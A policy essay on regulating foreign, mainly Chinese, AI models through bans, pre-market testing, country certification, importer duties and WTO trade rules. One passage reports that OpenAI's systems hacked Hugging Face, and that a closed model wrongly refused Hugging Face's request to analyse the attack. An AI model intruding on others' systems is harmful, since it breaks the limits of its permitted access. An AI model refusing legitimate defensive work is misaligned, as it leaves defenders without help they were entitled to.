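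The US government has banned DeepSeek from most of its own computers. The defence act for fiscal 2026 restricts government use of AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* explains that the act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with other companies' products built on its models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days to request an exception, for instance for mission-critical work.

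Private businesses and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

Most of the department's reasons concern the service that DeepSeek runs on its own servers in China, where the authorities could see what federal employees type. The order also covers agencies that run a downloaded DeepSeek model on their own computers, even though they would not have to send anything to China. For them, the main remaining concern is that the model might contain malware or other security flaws, which they could test for.

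The No Adversarial AI Act would go further by creating a public list of AI from companies associated with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and banning executive agencies from using that AI, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting. Krishnamoorthi tried to add a similar list to a defence bill in 2025 with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. Congress seems to have passed neither. In summer 2026, a ban on Chinese models in government systems was still only one of several ideas officials were floating, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

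No American measure bans Chinese models for everyone. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The list is also poorly suited to banning models, because it mainly controls what American companies may supply to a foreign firm, not what they may obtain from it.

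The US government can discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. For example, companies that want to join its programme for exporting American AI must leave Chinese open-weight models out of their proposals, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

A general ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). It would also have to cover derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

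A ban would also take away models that American firms use to defend themselves. When OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but the model misclassified the request as one for help with hacking and refused. Hugging Face then successfully analysed the attack with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, running it on its own computers, according to Just Security.

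*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. This is a strict form of importer liability that falls between a ban and no rule. Officials who wanted less regulation blocked the order, but by July 2026 supporters of restrictions had regained influence.

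No host can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so the order would probably have amounted to a ban on hosting. Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, wants enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models, but not enough to scare off the biggest cloud companies. He wrote that losing those hosts "will just drive startups to sketchier providers", in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A verification duty has the same problem if it requires more than a host can find out.

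### Testing models before sale

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in 2026 that AI models should reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A drug company must show the FDA that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Who Must Do What Under a Mandatory Federal AI Review* points out that AI regulation lacks the legally empowered agency, agreed kind of evidence and permanent scientific staff that drug regulation has.

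The White House's June 2026 order was voluntary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI laws, reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, all American or American-owned, to test their models before release. The administration's later framework excludes open models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," a lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

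Just Security proposes mandatory testing of all AI models, foreign and domestic, for dangers involving hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that failed couldn't enter the American market, and the government could withdraw one that later proved dangerous. China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens AI services before they reach its public. Proposals differ on who would do the testing. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

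Central testing, like a shared audit, costs much less than having every importer test models itself. If thirteen Chinese organisations each released four major models a year, testing all 52 would cost $104 million at the earlier figure of $2 million per thorough audit. That is about ten times CAISI's budget but less than a third of what food importers were expected to spend each year complying with their rule.

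This arithmetic applies only to original models. Testing all 100,000 of Qwen's derivatives would cost a government $2.5 billion, even at $25,000 each. Most derivatives have few users, so it would make more sense to test one only when a company wants to sell a product built on it.

Drug-style approval would also be slow. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. A ten-month review would have kept American hosts from offering it until May 2027. By then, better models would probably exist and anyone who wanted K3 would have downloaded it.

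A drug company applies for approval because it wants to sell the drug, but Moonshot can give away its weights without applying to anyone. To enforce its approval decisions, the government would have to forbid American hosts and product makers from offering unapproved models. Importers would still have a duty, but looking a model up on a list is much simpler than checking its developer.

### Certifying whole countries

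Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that governments should regulate their own developers and face trade penalties if they don't. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and audit governments, not companies, to certify that they enforce them. Member states would refuse to import any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to that country. The plan borrows from international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

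The proposal's main advantage is that it uses the power of a developer's own government. Moving to another country helps a developer only if that country is also certified, and then the developer faces the same standards. The proposal is a multilateral version of equivalence with a much harsher penalty, because a country that failed certification would lose exports well beyond AI.

The United States has used such pressure in aviation. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico reformed its regulator and regained its previous rating in September 2023. But the restriction applied to every Mexican airline, including the careful ones.

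Aeroplanes are easier to trace than AI. If engineers use an uncertified model to design a car's brakes, or a programmer writes software with an uncertified assistant, the product carries no mark of it. If customs officers took "supply chain" literally, they would need to know which AI tools every supplier's employees had used. A narrower rule covering only products that contain a model would be enforceable, but it would exert much less pressure.

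The plan also needs its members to be willing to punish powerful countries. The United States has no binding federal safety standard for developers, so an honest auditor might well refuse to certify it. A member such as Germany would then have to turn away American software or break the rule. A strong open-weight model published in a single uncertified country would also be available to everyone, including firms in certified countries. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts international governance among the approaches that fall short while AI is still advancing towards human-level ability.

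Just Security suggests a neutral international agency that would test models instead of certifying governments. That would avoid punishing a whole country for one developer's conduct, but every government would have to accept the agency's results.

### Regulating the foreign developer directly

The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall directly on the developer, which can retrain the model. One investigation by the European Commission covers every European user, and the Commission can receive documents that a developer would not show its customers. These could include the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment.

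CSIS finds that EU law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. California and New York impose duties only on developers. Legislators in both states dropped a requirement for outside evaluation before their bills became law, while Illinois kept one.

Direct regulation works best against developers that sell a lot in the regulator's market. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, €200 million of it from Europe, would face a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, or €30 million. That is less than two months of its European sales, so it would probably comply rather than leave. A developer with the same turnover but no European sales could owe the same fine and ignore it.

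If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, the copies that European companies have already downloaded will keep working. Requiring hosts to stop offering any model that the Commission had restricted would make such an order more effective. The EU's importer rules don't require this.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits seeking compensation for harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies can update their standards faster than an agency, and a developer that dislikes one certifier can choose another. Ball would certify companies rather than individual models because developers now change their models almost weekly.

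Foreign developers would have little reason to join in exchange for protection from American lawsuits. That protection is valuable to OpenAI but almost useless to a company in Hangzhou with no American assets, which is the kind of developer importer liability is supposed to reach.

Ball also acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply. A certificate might cover how the developer trained and tested a model, but not how the model behaves after that.

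A government could instead offer the protection to the domestic host. An American cloud company that offered only certified models would be safe from some lawsuits, so it would press developers for certificates or pay for the certification itself. As with negligence rules, though, a patient hurt by a certified model might get nothing. Competing certifiers would also be tempted to be lenient, as food auditors are. Ball says the proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", and Gujarat's experience suggests that assigning certifiers at random would be a stronger safeguard than letting developers choose them.

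### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Whom it reaches | Main cost | Evidence needed | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Hosts, large firms and government agencies | Users lose cheap models | Who made the model | Ends open commercial use, but copies remain |
| Government testing | Any firm that the law forbids to offer untested models | Testing staff and delay | Test results | Works for the published file, less well for derivatives |
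| Country certification | All developers in member countries, and exporters elsewhere | Lost trade and supply-chain tracing | Audits of foreign governments | One release from outside can spread everywhere |
| Direct regulation | Developers with sales or assets to lose | Paperwork for developers, staff for the regulator | The developer's documents and tests | Weak if the developer gives the model away |
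| Private certification | Developers that fear lawsuits | Certifiers' fees | The certifier's judgment | Can't cover what users change |
| Importer verification duty | Hosts, product makers and other commercial deployers | Repeated checks, unless firms share them | A file and tests for each use | Reaches firms that host or sell the model, but hardly any private users |

Several of the other approaches need something like an importer duty to cover open-weight models, even if that duty only requires hosts to check a model's hash against an official list.

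### What trade law allows

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government may not treat an imported product less favourably than a similar domestic one. It also may not favour one member's products over another's, so a measure aimed only at China needs a special justification. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, product rules must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety.

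Exceptions allow governments to protect human health and their own security, and a separate exemption lets them choose what they buy for their own use. China has not joined the WTO's agreement on government purchasing, so the American ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies is fairly safe legally. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry still called the ban discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" if it does substantive harm.

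A general ban on Chinese models would be much harder to justify on safety grounds. China could point out that testing would achieve the same aim with less damage to trade. The United States would probably rely on the security exception instead and argue, as it has before, that WTO judges can't review its decision. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia.

Which trade rules apply depends on whether a model is a good or a service. A medical device with a model inside it is a good, and access to a model on a server abroad is probably a service. Downloaded weights could be either, and no WTO ruling has settled the question. Equal treatment is a general rule for goods, but for services it covers only the sectors that each country has opened. Many countries, including the United States and the EU's members, have made broad commitments on computer services,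 so calling a model a service may not give them much more freedom.

Several trade agreements also bar governments from requiring source code as a condition of selling software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends this to algorithms in the code, but lets regulators ask for both in a specific investigation. A rule requiring every importer to obtain the developer's training code could break such a clause, while a rule requiring test results would be much safer. But the United States has no free-trade agreement with China or the EU, so these clauses don't protect the developers that matter most to American and German importers.

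Enforcement of all these rules has weakened. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. In *Thought for the week*, a comment on the American order that suspended Anthropic's models, the lawyer Hengesbaugh also notes that enforcement of the equal-treatment rules has diminished. But a government that ignores the rules still risks retaliation and gives others an excuse to treat its own companies the same way.

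### Could the duty cover only foreign models?

A government might argue that it needs the importer's help only with foreign developers, because it can inspect domestic ones itself. The United States tried a similar argument over petrol in the 1990s. Its clean-air rules let most domestic refiners measure progress against their own past fuel quality, but held foreign refiners to a fixed standard because officials said they couldn't easily verify foreign records. Venezuela and Brazil complained.

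In 1996 the Appellate Body ruled against the United States. It accepted that clean air was a legitimate aim, but found the discrimination unjustifiable because the United States had not seriously tried to arrange verification with the two governments and had considered the cost of the fixed standard to domestic refiners but not to foreign ones. The United States then let foreign refiners use their own records if they admitted American inspectors, named an agent to receive legal papers and posted a bond.

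That solution would suit AI. A foreign developer that admitted inspectors and posted a bond could spare its customers the verification duty, which would still apply to customers of all other foreign developers. Hardly any developer that gives its model away would do this, but a large one with paying customers might.

A rule that admits AI models only from certified countries could violate trade law, as a 1998 ruling on shrimp suggests. The United States had refused shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, even when the boat had used a turtle-safe net. The WTO's Appellate Body found this unjustifiable, but in 2001 it upheld a revised policy that accepted turtle-safe shipments from uncertified countries. A rule for AI would likewise need to give a careful developer in an uncertified country some way to prove that its model is safe.

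An American duty that covered only foreign models would look hard to defend at present, because federal rules don't require American developers to meet any safety standard. The food rule is easier to defend because domestic factories must meet the same standard and check any suppliers they rely on to control a hazard.

A matching domestic duty could take two forms. Congress could set a standard for American developers, have the government inspect them directly, and require importers to verify that foreign developers meet the same standard. The two groups would face different procedures, which trade law permits if foreign products are no worse off. Alternatively, Congress could make every commercial deployer check its model, wherever it came from. This would be legally safer and would catch dangerous American models too, but it would put a new cost on many more firms, most of which use American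 models.

Record-keeping rules can discriminate against imports. American rules once required shops to label meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The cheapest way for meat packers to keep the necessary records was to stop using foreign cattle. Canada and Mexico challenged the rules at the WTO and won, and in 2015 the WTO authorised about $1 billion a year in retaliation. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork within weeks. If AI importers had to collect records that didn't help to show whether a model was safe, a foreign government could make the same complaint.

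### Who can afford to comply?

Any of these rules could protect large American developers from cheap competition. Nearly 200 American start-ups have argued that restricting Chinese models would raise their costs and strengthen the bigger closed vendors, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, told his followers that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", Axios reported. The evidence for this is mixed, since OpenAI and Google later joined an industry letter opposing restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposes a blanket ban and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

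The start-ups' complaint is easy to check. At the average prices quoted earlier, switching to an open model saves $0.57 per million tokens. A firm that has to check only its open model gains from it only if these savings exceed the cost of the check:

| Yearly cost of the check | Tokens a year needed to cover it |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 351 billion |
| $25,000 | 44 billion |
| $10,000 | 18 billion |
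| $500 | 0.9 billion |

A company would need about a thousand programmers, each using 1.4 million tokens every working day, to use 351 billion tokens a year. If it used fewer, a $200,000 check would push it towards a closed model, which in the United States would usually be American. The objection is therefore right about a uniform duty.

Tiered duties address most of this concern. A small firm that runs an unaltered model from the official list could just record the model's hash, which would cost well under $500. A hospital would also test the model for its own use, as in the $25,000 example. Large hosts and firms that import an untested model would have to do the full $200,000 check, and a host could spread the cost over all its customers. The tiers should depend on how many people use the system and what they use it for, not on the firm's revenue.

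Applying the duty to domestic models as well would remove the price difference shown in the table, since a firm would have to check its model either way. Size would still be an advantage, because a large American developer could spread the cost of one set of safety documents over thousands of customers, while a small laboratory would have to spread the same cost over far fewer.

Exemptions also have to be neutral. In 2009 Congress banned most flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes sold in the United States came from Indonesia, while most menthol ones were American, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the ban treated Indonesia's product unfairly. If a threshold for AI exempted most American models and caught most Chinese ones, the American government would have to show that the difference in treatment reflected a difference in danger.
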